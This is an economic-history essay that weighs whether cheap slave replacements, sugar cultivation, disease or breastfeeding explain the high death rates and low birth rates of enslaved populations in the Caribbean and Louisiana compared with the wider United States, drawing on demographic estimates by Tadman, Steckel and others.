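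By the end of 1760, 17 of the 25 were still alive at Egypt. Two had escaped for good and one had been sold. Five had died, four from disease and one, a woman named Moll, by drowning herself. Losing five in about six years is no worse than Ward's average for the first three years alone. Either Thistlewood's haste was less deadly than Grainger would have expected or, as Radburn believes, other overseers were just as hasty, but 25 people are too few to tell which.

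### The case for a policy of buying

The best-known statement that owners deliberately wore people out and replaced them comes from John Newton, a slave ship captain who later campaigned against the trade. In a 1788 pamphlet, he recalled a conversation with a planter in Antigua in 1751. The planter told him that people had carefully compared the cost of two ways of managing slaves. They had concluded that it was much cheaper to drive slaves as hard as possible, feed them badly, and buy others when they wore out than to give them moderate work and plenty of food so that they lived to old age. The planter said he knew of several estates in Antigua where slaves seldom lived more than nine years.

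Newton was writing 37 years later and in support of a cause. He was also repeating what one planter had said about other people's calculations, and he gave no figures. But Newton was a slave trader when they spoke in 1751, so the planter had little reason to make his neighbours look bad. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* cites the conversation and says that until the 1760s it was generally cheaper to work people to death than to look after them.

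But Newton's planter was describing how to treat adults, and an owner could follow his advice while still welcoming children. In his study of Jamaica, the sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that owners were hostile to childbearing itself, because they saw it as a distraction from women's work, and that they often punished women who became pregnant. He also thought the enslaved were so demoralised that they lost interest in raising families.

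Several eighteenth-century witnesses support the first part of this. James Ramsay, a clergyman in St Kitts, wrote in 1784 that pregnant women often worked in the field gang until their last month and had many miscarriages as a result. He claimed that some managers were openly pleased, because a woman without a baby had no excuse for asking favours. Henry Coor, a millwright in Jamaica for 15 years, had often heard the overseers of absentee owners say that they would rather the children died than lived.

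Planters rejected this account. James Tobin, a sugar merchant and former planter, replied that he had seldom if ever seen a visibly pregnant woman doing hard work. He said mothers got at least a month off after birth and, while nursing, started later and finished earlier than other workers. He blamed the lack of children on disease, promiscuity, abortion, and mothers who didn't look after their babies. Both men were arguing about the future of the slave trade, and Tobin had money at stake.

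Morgan reports that about half of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless in the mid-eighteenth century, compared with 10 percent in the United States. This difference doesn't settle whether planters chose to buy rather than rear, because women can be childless for many reasons. Morgan stresses poor diet and the harsh routine of sugar work. At York, a Jamaican sugar estate, 147 of the 192 working women were in the field gangs in 1778, where they outnumbered the men. Worthy Park recorded one miscarriage for every 4.6 births. Hunger and exhaustion could have caused much of this childlessness even if owners had no view about children.

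Some women also avoided having children who would be enslaved. Robert Jackson, a doctor who had practised in Jamaica, had heard mothers wish their children dead, or never born, rather than see them punished every day. Sabrina Park, whom a Jamaican court tried for killing her three-month-old baby, said that she had worked enough for her master and would not raise a child to work for white people. Planters and their doctors claimed that abortion was common, but this claim let them deny responsibility for the low birth rate, and they often blamed abortion on women's morals.

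The surplus of men on slave ships also does not prove that planters had decided against births. Planters usually preferred men, but African sellers also offered fewer women, who were valuable in Africa as farmers. Planters' attitudes also changed over time. The earliest sugar planters in Barbados bought as many women as men, because men without wives complained. Sheridan thinks owners became hostile to childbearing as the sugar industry expanded, then changed their minds again late in the eighteenth century.

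### What a baby was worth

The historian Michael Tadman disputes the idea that planters had a policy against rearing children, pointing out that infants in the Caribbean had a positive price, about 5 to 10 percent of the price of an adult man. Infants in the United States were worth a similar fraction of an adult's price. In both places, this suggests that buyers expected to profit from raising a child.

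This is a strong objection to the claim that planters thought children worthless, but it doesn't show that they gained from pregnancies. By the time a baby could be sold, its mother had already lost time from work. At prices of around £60, an infant would have been worth £3 to £6. On Long's figures, a month's work was worth about £1.40, so two to four months of lost work would have cancelled out the baby's value. Miscarriages made this worse, because the owner lost the work and got no child. An owner could therefore be pleased to have a healthy baby on his estate and still resent the pregnancy.

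Such a low price also gave the owner little reason to spend money on keeping the baby alive. If extra rest for a nursing mother cost £2 and raised her baby's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, an owner with a £5 baby would spend £2 to gain an average of £1. He could refuse her the rest because he wanted this year's sugar more than a worker in 14 years' time, without comparing the price of enslaved Africans with the cost of rearing a child or deciding to buy his future workers.

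So owners' impatience is enough to explain the neglect of children. Some estates may have had a deliberate policy, and Newton's planter evidently thought he knew of a few. But the low price of enslaved Africans would have encouraged neglect even without one, because it kept down the price of a grown worker and therefore the value of any child who might become one.

Overseers had even less reason to care, because absentee owners judged them by the size of the crop. Lord Penrhyn wanted women on his Jamaican estates to have children, but in January 1805 his new agent there, Rowland Fearon, reported that the overseers seemed to discourage it. Fearon began moving women to lighter work as soon as he saw that they were pregnant. He also paid the midwife 6 shillings and 8 pence for each baby who reached one month, and gave the mother half as much.

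### Encouraging births while buying more people

Some owners encouraged births well before the slave trade was in danger. Richard Beckford's instructions of 1754, the ones Thistlewood copied, called for warm houses for women in childbirth and light work while they were nursing. Philip Gibbes of Barbados claimed to have sent similar advice to his manager before the American Revolution. He paid mothers rewards and gave them time off, from half a day a month for one child to half a day a week for four.

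Jamaica's government also began to encourage births in 1788. Under a law passed that year, owners paid overseers 20 shillings for every child who lived to 12 months and got the same amount back in tax. In 1792 the reward rose to £3, but only for births that increased the number of people on the estate. The new law also excused mothers of six living children from hard labour and exempted owners from tax on those women. The payments gave overseers a direct interest in babies, whom they had previously had little reason to care about.

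Prices were rising in these years, so this looks like the expected response to higher replacement costs. But abolitionists were also attacking the slave trade in Parliament, and colonial assemblies wanted to look humane. After the revolt in Saint-Domingue began in 1791, Jamaican planters also feared newly arrived Africans, believing them more likely to rebel than Creoles. In 1797 Jamaica's assembly put a tax of £10 on every imported person over 25, because the governor and others blamed older Africans for past rebellions. Collins mentioned both duty and price in 1803, and there is no way to tell how much each mattered to most owners.

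Whatever the reason, planters did not buy fewer people. The revolt destroyed much of Saint-Domingue, the world's largest sugar producer, and within five years the London price of coffee had more than doubled and that of raw sugar had risen by about a fifth. Planters who wanted to profit from these prices could not wait for children to grow up. Jamaica imported nearly 144,000 Africans in the 1790s, more than in any earlier decade, including a record 23,000 in 1793.

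Births slowly came to make up a larger share of additions to the enslaved population of the British Caribbean. Burnard reports that the share rose from 16 percent in the first decade of the eighteenth century to 29 percent in the 1760s and 31 percent in the 1790s. Even in the 1790s, more than two-thirds of the additions came from slave ships. In Jamaica, between 1801 and the end of the legal trade in 1808, deaths exceeded births by nearly 42,000, and the enslaved population grew only because planters kept more than 58,000 new arrivals.

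## Did the 1808 import ban make the US enslaved population grow?

Births began to exceed deaths among enslaved people in Maryland and Virginia by about 1710, almost a century before the federal import ban. Some accounts, such as Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The South's Peculiar Institution*, nevertheless credit the ban with making the enslaved population grow. Planters in the two colonies could still buy Africans in 1710, and imports rose from about 750 people a year around 1700 to about 1,500 a year after 1720, according to Engerman, Sutch and Wright's *Slavery*.

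### How births overtook deaths

In North America, as in the Caribbean, about two-thirds of the captives who arrived were male. Suppose ships land 600 men and 300 women in a colony, and each woman has three children who live to adulthood. Those 900 children only replace the 900 people who arrived. But about half of them, 450, are girls. If each of these girls also goes on to have three children who live to adulthood, the next generation numbers 1,350. The population grows by half, even though each woman has no more children than her mother did.

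Creoles also didn't have to survive seasoning, and Creole women seem to have raised more children. The historian Russell Menard found that the number of children per woman rose in four Maryland counties before 1730. The historian J. David Hacker, in estimating the enslaved population, assumes that two-thirds of this rise came from more births and the rest from fewer child deaths.

Imports of enslaved people to Maryland and Virginia peaked by 1740, according to Our American Revolution's *The African American Population in the Colonies*, and within a decade or so perhaps three-quarters of black Virginians were native-born. By then, each new shipload was too small relative to the existing population to change the ratio of men to women much.

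The popular account may therefore have cause and effect partly backwards. Dunn writes that Virginia banned imports in 1778 because its planters had as many Africans as they wanted. Engerman and colleagues also think growth through births helps explain why the South accepted the federal ban.

### Why South Carolina was later

For decades, the people enslaved by South Carolina's rice planters died faster than they had children. *South Carolina Slave Prices, 1722-1809* (Mancall, Rosenbloom and Weiss, 2000) describes them building dikes and canals and weeding in mud that could be knee-deep. Between 1720 and 1740, planters imported more than 32,000 people, but the enslaved population rose by only 18,000. Most of the difference must have come from deaths exceeding births.

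Planters in both Virginia and South Carolina could buy Africans, so access to replacements can't explain why births overtook deaths so much sooner in Virginia. The difference in crops is a likelier reason. Engerman and colleagues describe rice growing in the lowlands as unhealthy and arduous, and use this to explain why slavery was more prominent there than in the tobacco colonies.

South Carolina also kept importing for longer. After a revolt in 1739, the colony put a prohibitive duty on new captives, but the duty lapsed in 1744 and imports later recovered. During the Revolution, the region's enslaved population fell by about 25,000, as some people fled and armies took others. Planters bought nearly 20,000 people in the 1780s to make up for the losses. The state closed its ports to the trade in 1787 but reopened them at the end of 1803, when cotton was booming and people expected a federal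 ban. Traders landed tens of thousands of Africans there over the next four years.

### Growth before and after the ban

If the ban had started the growth, the census should show a jump after 1808. The populations below come from Evans (1962), in *The Economics of American Negro Slavery, 1830-1860*.

| Census year | Enslaved population | Growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,897 | |
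| 1800 | 893,041 | 28% |
| 1810 | 1,191,364 | 33% |
| 1820 | 1,538,038 | 29% |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 31% |
| 1840 | 2,487,455 | 24% |
| 1850 | 3,204,761 | 29% |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 23% |

The enslaved population grew fastest in 1800–10, the decade of the last rush of imports and the Louisiana Purchase, and its growth gradually slowed after that. The slowdown looks larger if we include free black people. *Negro population*, a chapter by McClelland and Zeckhauser, gives growth of 38 percent for the whole black population in 1800–10 and 22 percent in 1850–60, and calls the decline a continual puzzle.

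Imports contributed to growth before 1808, so natural increase may have risen somewhat after the ban, but it was already high. Even if ships had brought 50,000 people in the 1790s, about an eighth of all the Africans ever landed in North America, the enslaved population would have grown by about 21 percent that decade without them. Hacker estimates that about 10 million people in total lived in slavery in the United States and the colonies before it. Fewer than one in twenty of them had come on a slave ship.

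### What the ban did to prices

The ban removed the limit that imports had placed on slave prices. In New Orleans, the price of a young male field hand rose sharply after 1807, peaked in 1819–20 and again in 1837–39, then fell until the mid-1840s. By 1860 it had reached a record of about $1,500. According to Engerman and colleagues, the total value of enslaved people rose from $291 million in 1805 to more than $3 billion in 1860. The number of enslaved people rose less than fourfold, so their average price must have more than doubled.

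But slave prices had been rising long before the ban. In South Carolina, the price of an adult man more than doubled between the 1760s and the early nineteenth century, an increase that Mancall and colleagues attribute mainly to the price of rice. After 1808, slave prices mostly followed British demand for cotton. We can't tell from these prices alone how much of the later rise came from the ban.

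When higher cotton prices raised slave prices, they also made it more profitable to work enslaved people harder, so owners did not necessarily take better care of them. Over the whole period, though, slave prices rose faster than other prices while cotton became cheaper, which should have encouraged owners to take more care.

### Hires and returns

Many owners rented people out by the year, often at auctions on the courthouse steps around January 1. In 1857 the Virginia and Tennessee Railroad had 643 workers, of whom 435 were hired slaves. Some belonged to owners who temporarily had too many workers, and others to estates left to widows and children.

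Evans used these rents to estimate what owners earned on their investment. If an owner collects a net yearly rent h on a worker who costs P and has a chance m of dying during the year, then his rate of return is roughly

r = h/P − m

For example, if a worker costs $1,000, brings in $120 a year and has a 2 percent annual risk of death, the owner earns about 10 percent a year. Evans's method also accounts for how the risk of death changes with age. It doesn't require working out how much of a plantation's profit came from its workers rather than its land.

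He also found mistakes in earlier calculations that made slavery look unprofitable. One historian wrote that Colonel J. M. Williams of South Carolina earned only 2.7 percent on his investment in 1849, but that historian had first subtracted 7 percent interest on nearly all the capital. Before that deduction, Williams had earned almost 9.7 percent. According to Econlib, later research puts the average return on slave ownership at 8 to 10 percent, about the same as other American investments.

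An employer who hired an enslaved person for a year lost much less than the owner if that person died, unless the contract made the employer pay for the death. Without such a term, high slave prices gave the employer little reason to be careful.

### The trade to the Lower South

After the ban, a Mississippi planter could still buy replacements, but from Virginia or Maryland instead of Africa. About a million enslaved people moved from the coast to newer states such as Alabama and Mississippi between 1790 and 1860, according to the American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S.* Engerman and colleagues report that roughly half were sold and half moved with their owners.

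Mississippi's enslaved population rose from 17,088 in 1810 to 436,631 in 1860, while Virginia's rose only from 392,516 to 490,865. If Virginia's had grown as fast as the country's, it would have reached about 1.3 million. Most of the difference consists of people whom owners sold or moved out of Virginia, and the children those people had elsewhere.

The domestic slave trade spread high replacement costs across the South, because a Virginia owner could sell surplus workers to a cotton planter. It also gave owners a reason to value births on estates that needed no more labour, such as Mount Airy.

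### Did owners breed people for sale?

Abolitionists claimed that owners on the worn-out soils of the Upper South made their living by breeding people for sale. The economic historian Richard Sutch argued in 1975 that owners interfered with fertility to get more children. One piece of evidence is that older states such as Georgia and South Carolina had somewhat more women than men, as we would expect if some states specialised in raising children and others in using their labour.

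But such a surplus can have other causes. Louisiana's sugar planters, for instance, bought about two men for every woman, which left more women in the states that supplied them. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman rejected the idea of systematic breeding and thought owners had encouraged families and welcomed the children. Michael Tadman read thousands of letters in which slave traders discussed in great detail the people they bought and sold, and he found no mention of a breeding farm.

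Tadman's evidence makes it unlikely that such farms were common, because traders would have been their main customers. It is much weaker evidence about whether women on ordinary plantations were pressured to have children, because traders had little reason to write about that. An owner could profit from births without a special farm. He could reward mothers, push people to marry young, or sell a woman who had no children.

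Some owners calculated the financial value of births. In 1820 Thomas Jefferson wrote to his son-in-law John Wayles Eppes that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm, because her children added to the owner's capital while the man's produce was soon consumed. In 1819, after five small children had died in four years on one of his estates, Jefferson told his manager he feared the overseers were not giving mothers enough time to look after their children. He had financial reasons to want more births, but he still had trouble getting his overseers to act on them.

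### Sending expensive workers to malarial land

High prices for enslaved people did not stop slaveholders from making them work in dangerous places. Allen and colleagues combined the 1860 censuses of free and enslaved people to compare where each group lived and worked. Free workers tended to live where malaria risk was lower, but enslaved workers did not. Where malaria was worse, free workers were less likely to work in agriculture and enslaved workers were more likely to.

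The census did not record enslaved people's occupations, so Allen and colleagues assumed that everyone aged 16 to 50 worked in the same sector as their owner. This put 1.60 million of 1.94 million workers in agriculture. The assumption will often be wrong, for example when a lawyer owned a farm or a farmer hired people out to a railroad. The malaria measure is also an estimate, based on local climate and growing conditions. Warm, wet land may have attracted slave owners for reasons other than malaria, and many people of West African descent had some inherited resistance to the disease.

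Even so, the prices are consistent with owners accepting a risk if the crop paid for it. Free workers earned more in unattractive places, presumably because they would not go there otherwise. Enslaved people sold for less in such places, so their owners lost some of that sale value, but owners did not need enslaved people's consent to work them there.

### Did higher prices improve people's diets?

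The law that banned imports also required captains to list every enslaved person they carried along the coast, to prevent the smuggling of Africans. These lists give people's ages and heights. Steckel (2004), in *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood*, collected 146,168 of these records and compared the heights with modern standards. The table shows what percentage of well-nourished people today are shorter than the average enslaved person of the same age and sex.

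| Age | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5–9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10–14 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 15–19 | 3.0 | 15.8 |
| 23–49 | 16.9 | 24.7 |

The children were tiny, but they caught up a great deal after about age ten, when most of them started work. Hard work uses up energy, so it would normally slow a child's growth. Steckel concludes that owners must have fed children much better once they began to work. Other economists attribute more of the children's small size to disease, but he doubts that disease eased so much at just the age when work began.

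Steckel also tested whether owners fed people better when slave prices rose. He estimated how fast children grew each year by comparing, for example, five-year-olds in one year with six-year-olds in the next. Growth sped up about three years after slave prices rose relative to the price of pork, the most expensive part of enslaved people's diet. If the price of a field hand rose by the value of ten barrels of pork, children later grew about 6 percent faster than average.

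This is some of the most direct evidence that owners took better care of enslaved people who would sell for more. But it covers only 39 years, and Steckel chose the three-year lag because it fitted the data best, which makes a chance result more likely. Cheaper pork could also have improved diets without any change in slave prices. And most of the children in the sample were at least ten, so the result is weak evidence about younger ones.

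Historians also disagree about what adult heights show. Several sets of records give an average of about 67 inches for enslaved men, taller than many European workers of the time. Fogel took this as a sign of a good diet. Tadman objects that all these records over-represent tall people, because traders wanted strong workers, the army turned away short recruits, and the people whom owners freed had probably eaten better than most. He found lists made for sewing shirts on two plantations, where the 55 adult men averaged only 64.6 inches.

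Fifty-five men are too few to establish an average for the whole South, but Tadman's objection to the other records is a good one. By the same reasoning, if traders left the smallest and weakest children behind, the typical enslaved child was even shorter than the shipping lists suggest.

### The deaths of children

About 46 percent of enslaved children in the United States died before age 15, excluding stillbirths, compared with 28 percent of white children in the South. The population grew anyway because women had so many children. Hacker cites estimates of nearly 60 births a year per thousand black people in the nineteenth century. If the enslaved population had the same birth rate and grew by about 25 per thousand a year, its annual death rate must have been about 35 per thousand.

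Many of those who died were babies. Plantation records often left out infants who died soon after birth, so Steckel (1985), in *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children*, used the heights of three- and four-year-olds to infer that newborns had weighed only about 5.1 pounds on average. From this he estimated that 30 to 35 percent of babies died in their first year. At nearly 60 births per thousand people, that would be around 20 infant deaths per thousand, or more than half of all deaths.

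The birth weight is uncertain because Steckel estimated the link between weight and height from only eight groups of children in poor populations. Enslaved children were slightly shorter, relative to modern standards, than the shortest of these groups. But his result agrees with at least one planter's view. *A Dreadful Childhood* (1986) quotes Thomas Affleck, who wrote in 1851 that half of those born died within a year. The same article puts total losses, including stillbirths, at nearly half.

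Steckel thinks that hard work during pregnancy was probably the main cause of low birth weights. Owners could see the extra cotton that a pregnant woman picked, but he doubts they understood that the work harmed her baby, because doctors did not begin to study the benefits of rest for the unborn child until the late nineteenth century.

Owners could see that young children were hungry, but feeding them better was a poor investment. Steckel calculated the return on giving children more pork, assuming generously that it would halve their death rate and let them start work at eight. The owner would have earned 1.2 percent a year on the cost of the food, compared with about 10 percent from buying another worker.

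The protection that a high replacement cost gave enslaved people therefore depended on their age. Prices peaked in the mid-to-late twenties, when a death would cost an owner the most. A newborn's price was only about a fifteenth of its mother's, so an owner could welcome births, as some did in the Caribbean, and still not find it profitable to spend much on keeping the children alive. Prices fell as people grew old, so owners had little financial reason to look after those who could no longer work.

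## Was sugar the cause rather than cheap replacements?

Michael Tadman argues that the crop mattered most, citing the sugar plantations of southern Louisiana. Deaths among enslaved people there still outnumbered births, even though a young male field hand cost about $1,500 in New Orleans by 1860 and American planters had been unable to buy Africans legally for half a century. At least 60 to 70 percent of the Africans who survived the Atlantic crossing ended up on sugar plantations, but in the United States never more than about 6 percent of enslaved people worked in sugar.

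If he is right, the enslaved population fell in the Caribbean and rose in the United States mainly because the Caribbean grew sugar and the United States grew other crops.

### Why sugar work was so hard

Planting began with cane holing, in which gangs dug holes for the new canes by hand. They also dug ditches, spread manure and hauled wood for the boiling house. *Essays on Violence, Health, and Family Dynamics* (Beigelman 2024) reports that planters in the French islands replanted cane every year, while coffee trees bear for years. The extra work left enslaved people less time to grow their own food, so their diet was often poorest when they most needed to eat well.

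The harvest was harder still. Cut cane spoils, whereas picked cotton could be stored until a planter had the labour or equipment to prepare it for market. In Louisiana, a severe frost could also ruin any cane still standing. Planters there therefore ran their mills day and night, usually from October to January, and gangs had to cut and haul cane fast enough to keep the mills supplied. Witnesses told the US Treasury in 1846 that the boiling season required about seventy eighteen-hour days of labour, equivalent to more than thirty forty-hour weeks. Exhausted people worked beside vats of boiling juice and rollers that could crush a limb.

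The mill gave planters a financial reason to push this hard. In the late 1820s, a steam engine and mill for a Louisiana estate cost at least $6,000, and the planter earned nothing on that money while the machinery stood idle.

Planters wanted strong adults for this work, especially men. In the British Caribbean around 1820, men in their prime sold for 10 to 30 percent more than women (Higman 1986, *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*). But women did heavy labour too, digging cane holes and working nights in the sugar factories alongside the men, with some concessions when they were pregnant or nursing. Men had a better chance of getting out of field work, because planters kept nearly all the skilled trades for them.

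Births produce about equal numbers of boys and girls, so a planter who wanted two men for every woman had to keep buying people. Slave traders in Virginia and the Carolinas knew that New Orleans buyers wanted sturdy young men, and some advertised for people "suited to the New Orleans market". Buyers in the rest of the Lower South took roughly equal numbers of men and women.

### Counting the losses in Louisiana

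Tadman studied the thirteen Louisiana parishes (counties) that grew most of the country's cane sugar. Every ten years, the census counted the enslaved people living there. To find out whether births exceeded deaths, he had to estimate how many people the planters bought between censuses.

Tadman started with the surviving coastal shipping lists for ships arriving in New Orleans in the 1840s, which name 18,647 people. Harriet Beecher Stowe, the author of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, had separately collected customs records of shipments from Baltimore. Only 67 percent of the people in her records appear in the surviving lists, so he raised his total to 27,831.

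He worked out how many of them went to sugar planters from the share who were male. Males made up 58.43 percent of the people on the ships, 67.55 percent of those the sugar parishes bought, and about 50 percent of those who went elsewhere. If a share s went to sugar, then

67.55s + 50(1 − s) = 58.43

which gives s = 0.48. About four-fifths of that 48 percent went to the thirteen parishes. Tadman then added people who came by ship from Mobile, overland, or down the Mississippi. For the 1850s he combined shipping lists from the start of the decade with a trader's report that about 3,000 people were for sale in New Orleans in December 1859.

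| | 1840–1850 | 1850–1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved population at the start | 51,792 | 73,829 |
| Estimated purchases | 26,783 | 26,970 |
| Starting population plus purchases | 78,575 | 100,799 |
| Enslaved population at the end | 73,829 | 87,340 |
| People missing | 4,746 | 13,459 |
| Natural decrease | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| Natural increase expected at the usual US rate | 27.8% | 23.4% |

Tadman regards these losses as minimums. He thinks that he undercounted the overland trade in the 1840s and that the true decrease in that decade was also at least 13 percent.

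The estimate for the 1840s is fragile, though. If he overestimated purchases by about 4,700 people, there was no natural decrease at all. The result for the 1850s is much safer, because births would have matched deaths only if planters bought half as many people as he estimates. Even if they bought nobody, natural growth would have been only 18 percent that decade, less than the 23.4 percent expected, so natural growth in the sugar parishes was clearly low whatever the exact number of purchases.

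### Adult deaths and missing children

At normal American rates of survival and birth, the thirteen parishes would have had about 121,230 enslaved people in 1860, including those bought during the decade and their children. They had 33,890 fewer. Tadman divided this shortfall by age. There would have been 82,440 people aged ten or over, but the census counted 67,520. He attributes the difference of 14,920, or 44 percent of the shortfall, to extra deaths in this age group, which he calls adult mortality. The other 56 percent of the shortfall was in children under ten.

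He attributes about 40 percent of the shortage of children to the shortage of women, and the rest to each woman having fewer surviving children. The whole shortfall breaks down roughly as follows.

| Cause | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Extra deaths among people aged ten or over | 44% |
| Too few women of childbearing age | 22% |
| Fewer surviving children per woman | 34% |

Only the last of these mixes births with deaths. Overworked and underfed women conceived less often, had more stillbirths and bore weaker babies. We can't use the census to distinguish a child who died at two from one who was never born.

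The estimate of extra adult deaths depends heavily on how many people planters bought. If they bought half as many as Tadman thinks, it falls from 14,920 to about 3,700. The evidence about children is firmer because it comes directly from the census. In 1860 the sugar parishes had 922 enslaved children under ten for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 49, compared with 1,320 in the South as a whole.

Some of that gap comes from the slave trade, since women sold to Louisiana often had to leave children behind. But the average for all the states that were net buyers of enslaved people was 1,104, still well above the figure for the sugar parishes.

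### The cotton parishes

Southern Louisiana was unhealthy even for white people, so disease might seem a better explanation than sugar. Malaria was a much bigger problem on plantations than yellow fever and cholera, which were notorious in New Orleans but caused few of the plantation deaths.

Cotton parishes in western Louisiana are a useful comparison because most of them were in the same high-risk malaria belt as most of the sugar parishes. Their planters also bought people from older states, but they bought roughly equal numbers of men and women. The cotton parishes had 1,226 children for every 1,000 women, about a third more than the sugar parishes.

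Neither malaria nor any general feature of Louisiana slavery easily explains that difference. But Tadman's comparison covers children and the sex ratio, and he gives no matching estimate of adult deaths in the cotton parishes. Malaria could therefore have killed many of the adults who died on the sugar plantations, especially if hard work had weakened them.

### Why high prices did not prevent the losses

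The people Louisiana sugar planters bought were American-born, so they had not recently survived a slave ship, and they were very expensive. If a high replacement cost were enough to make owners keep their workers alive and raise children, births should have outnumbered deaths in the sugar parishes.

Losses in Louisiana's sugar parishes were not much smaller than Jamaica's. Tadman estimates that in the 1850s, deaths in these parishes exceeded births by about 1.7 percent of the average population each year. Sheridan's figure for Jamaica in the last quarter of the eighteenth century is 2.0 percent, which includes deaths among Africans in seasoning. High prices for enslaved people may have reduced Louisiana's losses, but did not come close to ending them.

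This is consistent with the owner's calculation, because sugar raised the value of extra work. In the earlier invented example, the harsher regime was more profitable as long as a replacement cost less than 80. If the extra output had been worth 20 per worker instead of 4, that limit would have been 400. A sugar planter with cane about to freeze and an expensive mill to keep busy could therefore profit from working people to death even when replacements cost too much for a tobacco planter to profit from doing the same.

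High prices did even less to protect births. A woman's children might be worth a great deal in twenty years, but the planter wanted men who could cut cane this October.

### Sugar and coffee in the French islands

We can also compare plantations that grew different crops in the same colony, where planters could buy workers on much the same terms.

*Experience of Slavery, Transition to Freedom* (Beigelman 2026) uses the registers of enslaved people's births and deaths that the French government required in Guadeloupe and Martinique from 1837. Sugar plantations recorded 125 deaths for every 100 births, and coffee plantations 117. Appraisals from eighteenth-century Martinique suggest that the price of workers doesn't explain the difference. Appraisers valued the average enslaved person on a sugar plantation within 1 percent of the average person on a plantation growing other crops, and women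 made up 51 percent of both groups.

Sugar was not confined to the unhealthiest land. It could grow in nearly every parish, and parishes with more cane had much the same soil as those with less. Many planters grew other crops because they could not afford a sugar mill.

On these figures, the crop made only a small difference when prices were about the same. Deaths also exceeded births on coffee plantations, though these averaged only about two births a year each, so the ratio is imprecise. The gap between the crops was wider in the British Caribbean. An earlier study by Higman, which Beigelman cites, found that 50 in every 1,000 enslaved people died each year on sugar plantations there, compared with 30 on coffee plantations.

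In the 2024 thesis, Beigelman compares parishes by how much of their farmland was in cane. Each year about 3 percent of enslaved people died in the parishes with more cane and 2.2 percent in the others, measured against the population in 1820. In a sample of seven Guadeloupe parishes, people aged 20 to 40 accounted for 38 percent of deaths where cane dominated and 29 percent elsewhere. Part of that difference could be because the cane parishes had more adults.

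The timing of deaths is more revealing. In the cane parishes, people of working age died most often in May and June, at the peak of the harvest, when the work was heaviest. Deaths of young children peaked between November and January in both kinds of parish. The timing of the adult deaths suggests that disease alone did not cause the extra deaths among adults.

Deaths in the cane parishes also rose between 1837 and 1847, after France's 1831 ban on the slave trade, while births stayed about the same. Beigelman links the rise to competition from sugar beet grown in France and to growing talk of abolition. Planters responded by producing as much as they could, and sugar exports per enslaved worker rose about 12 percent relative to coffee.

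The ban should have made owners more careful, but an owner who expected to lose his workers to abolition in a few years had less future work to protect. The rise in deaths is what we would expect if owners followed the formula and had little time left. It is also consistent with other causes, since many things changed in the islands during those ten years.

### Was disease the cause?

Philip Curtin's explanation begins with migration, because people who move to a place with unfamiliar diseases have had no chance to build up resistance, whatever the climate. Curtin thought that perhaps a third of newly arrived Africans died during seasoning, and that illness lowered the fertility of many who survived. Because captives were cheap, planters kept buying them, and births could exceed deaths only once a colony's growth slowed and it imported fewer people.

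This explains a lot about deaths in colonies that were importing heavily. It also gives cheap replacements an important role, because they kept the ships coming. But it doesn't explain why births overtook deaths in Virginia more than a century before they did in Jamaica, although both had imported mostly male groups of Africans into unfamiliar disease environments. Tadman argues that tobacco planters did not need a permanent surplus of men, so they could rely on families once enough people had been born in Virginia.

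Disease among African newcomers doesn't explain what happened in Louisiana either. Sugar planters there bought people from Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, who may have met new strains of malaria but did not face the usual dangers of seasoning. Planters in the cotton parishes bought similar people, who had many more children than those in the sugar parishes. South Carolina's rice district had worse malaria than the sugar parishes, but its enslaved population still had a slight natural increase by the nineteenth century. Barbados had little malaria, yet its enslaved population had a natural decrease for most of its history.

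### Was breastfeeding the cause?

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman thought historians had exaggerated the difference in death rates. They calculated that enslaved people in Jamaica between 1817 and 1834 died at only slightly higher rates than those in the United States. They argued that the main difference was in births, because African women in the Caribbean kept up a custom of breastfeeding for two years or more. Breastfeeding delays the return of fertility, so these women would have had fewer children. As evidence, Fogel and Engerman pointed to lists of mothers and children, which show longer gaps between siblings in the Caribbean.

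A rough calculation supports them on the importance of births. According to Higman, about 53 percent of enslaved Jamaicans lived on sugar estates in 1830. If 50 per 1,000 of them died each year, and 30 per 1,000 of other enslaved Jamaicans, the overall death rate was about 41 per 1,000, compared with around 35 in the United States. But the United States had nearly 60 births per 1,000 enslaved people, while Jamaica must have had fewer than 41, because its enslaved population was shrinking. The gap in births was therefore at least three times the gap in deaths. Caribbean registers left out many babies who died soon after birth, so the real gap in deaths was probably larger and the gap in births smaller.

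Tadman objects that Fogel and Engerman chose years after the slave trade had ended, when seasoning no longer killed thousands of people. That is a good objection to using their figures for the eighteenth century, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that low birth rates were a large part of the problem after 1807.

Breastfeeding is a weaker explanation for those low birth rates. Women in the Louisiana sugar parishes also had few surviving children, although they had grown up in the same states as other American women and had no more contact with African customs. Long gaps between siblings can also occur because a child born in between died, or because the mother had a stillbirth, was too badly fed to conceive, or lost her partner.

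The custom may well have lowered births among African mothers, but it can't explain the widespread childlessness that Morgan reports, because breastfeeding can only delay births after a woman's first.

### Sugar without a slave trade

Tadman thinks natural decrease required sugar, slavery and access to a slave trade together, not sugar alone. Jamaica kept growing sugar after emancipation, and by about 1840 its births exceeded its deaths.

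Barbados is his example of sugar and slavery without much of a slave trade. From about 1817, births exceeded deaths among its enslaved population, which happened on no other British sugar island. By the end of the legal trade, Barbados relied on imported captives much less than its neighbours did. In 1817 it had 84 enslaved males for every 100 females, and only 7 percent of its enslaved people were African-born, compared with over 35 percent in Jamaica and over half in Trinidad. With so many women and so few recent arrivals, Barbados had a high birth rate.

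Planters in Barbados also put enslaved children to work earlier, with more than 40 percent in the fields by age nine, compared with about 5 percent in Trinidad. Higman thinks these large gangs of children help explain how planters kept up output while demanding relatively few hours from the strongest adults. So Barbados may have had fewer deaths partly because children did some of the work. Barbados shows that births could exceed deaths on a sugar island, but not that the usual sugar regime became harmless once there were enough women.

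Louisiana planters had access to a slave trade, but not to cheap replacements, because prices were very high. Access let them keep choosing men over women, which lowered births regardless of price. Low prices would have encouraged owners to buy more people and to take greater risks with their lives. Jamaican planters had both a slave trade and low prices for most of the eighteenth century, so the effects of access and price are hard to separate there.

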